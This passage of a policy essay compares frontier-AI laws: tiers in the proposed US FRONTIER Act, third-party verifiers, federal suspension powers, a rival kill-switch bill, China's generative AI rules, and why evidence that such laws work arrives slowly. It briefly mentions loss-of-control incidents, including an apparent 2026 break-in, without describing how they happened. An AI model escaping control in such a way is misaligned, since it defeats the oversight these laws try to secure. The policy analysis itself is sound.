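| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a risk plan; pay for a yearly outside audit; register; report on internal use every three months |
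| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The spending tests bring the bill close to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal. An earlier draft set a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, as California does. Suppose a startup earns $30 million a year and spends $700 million a year on AI. Its revenue would be far below California's threshold, but over three years it would have earned $90 million and spent $2.1 billion, so the bill would treat it as large. But a laboratory that sells nothing would stay in the lowest tier even if it spent $20 billion, because a developer has to meet both financial tests. If it also released nothing, it would have to report incidents but would not need a risk plan or an audit.

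An auditor checks whether a company has followed its own plan, while a verifier judges whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough. They are good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. A model expected to bring $50 billion in benefits, with a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, could pass because the expected loss would be $10 billion. Arbel and colleagues' maximin rule would probably reject it. The bill doesn't settle how a verifier should value a life, or whether benefits to a developer's shareholders can offset risks to everybody else.

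Ball's plan for private regulators would protect developers from some lawsuits. The bill would instead protect the verifiers, whom injured people could sue only for wilful misconduct. A careless verifier's main risk would be losing its licence.

The bill would also give the Secretary of Commerce legal authority to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on new findings. The developer could get a hearing and go to court after a final order. Federal officials could not restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way, so they could not improvise as they did in June unless they gave a different reason.

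Unlike SB 53, the bill counts any loss of control as a critical incident, even if no one is injured, so it would probably cover break-ins like those of 2026. Officials could raise its thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If dangerous abilities become cheaper to develop, as Ball and Hanson expect, the thresholds would need to fall, and only Congress could lower them.

A rival bill shows how easily a definition can exclude a case it should cover. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during structured testing. It would therefore probably not have covered the break-in.

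As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also divide the work between the federal government and the states. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning the disclosure of catastrophic risks, audits or incident reports. They could still regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, protect children and apply their general laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, as the kind of law the restriction on states would displace. General constraints would thus become mainly a federal matter, while states would keep many domain constraints.

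That division may not last. On November 19 Trahan published an outline under which stricter state laws would remain in force, but the new text had not appeared by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, and that she would add audits for AI that helps to build new models. Amodei's November plan addresses a similar concern. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to introduce a new one in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

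### China's rules for public services

China's regulators set limits on generative services offered to the public. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm before it offers the Chinese public a generative service that could influence public opinion. The content must respect "core socialist values", and the Measures also forbid discrimination and require respect for copyright and privacy.

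This general constraint applies to a recipe chatbot as well as one for legal advice, but its purpose has little to do with the catastrophes that worry Amodei. A 2024 technical standard requires companies to ask the model at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to 90% of them. A 10% failure rate may be tolerable for rude or politically unwelcome remarks, but a test that permits it would be useless as a safeguard against help with a virus.

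The Measures exempt developers that don't offer a service to the public in China. A company could therefore train a very capable model and use it for its own research without the assessment, while California's law calls for reports on this kind of internal use every three months. The Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, which shows that a government can check services before release on a large scale. The registrations are evidence that companies comply, but they don't show whether the services became safer.

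### What a law's existence can prove

The EU has combined both kinds of limit in one law, and the United States has spread them over several governments. These choices are evidence of what politicians thought necessary and could pass. Someone who thinks domain rules are enough can reply that the politicians were wrong, or that they gave in to a public alarmed by chatbots.

The American laws also borrow from one another, so their agreement is not independent. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, Utah's bill borrowed the same thresholds, and the FRONTIER Act takes its definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word from California's SB 53. If California's legislators made a mistake about which models to cover, the others have probably copied it.

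Evidence that a law prevents catastrophes will be slow to arrive even if the law works. Suppose a country has a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe each year without a law and a 1% chance with one. A year without a catastrophe is then 98% likely without the law and 99% likely with it, so it provides almost no evidence about whether the law works. Someone who began with even odds that the law works would need about 68 such years in a row to reach odds of two to one. Unfair lending decisions are common enough for a regulator to measure within a year or two, but Europe's rules on them will not begin until the end of 2027.
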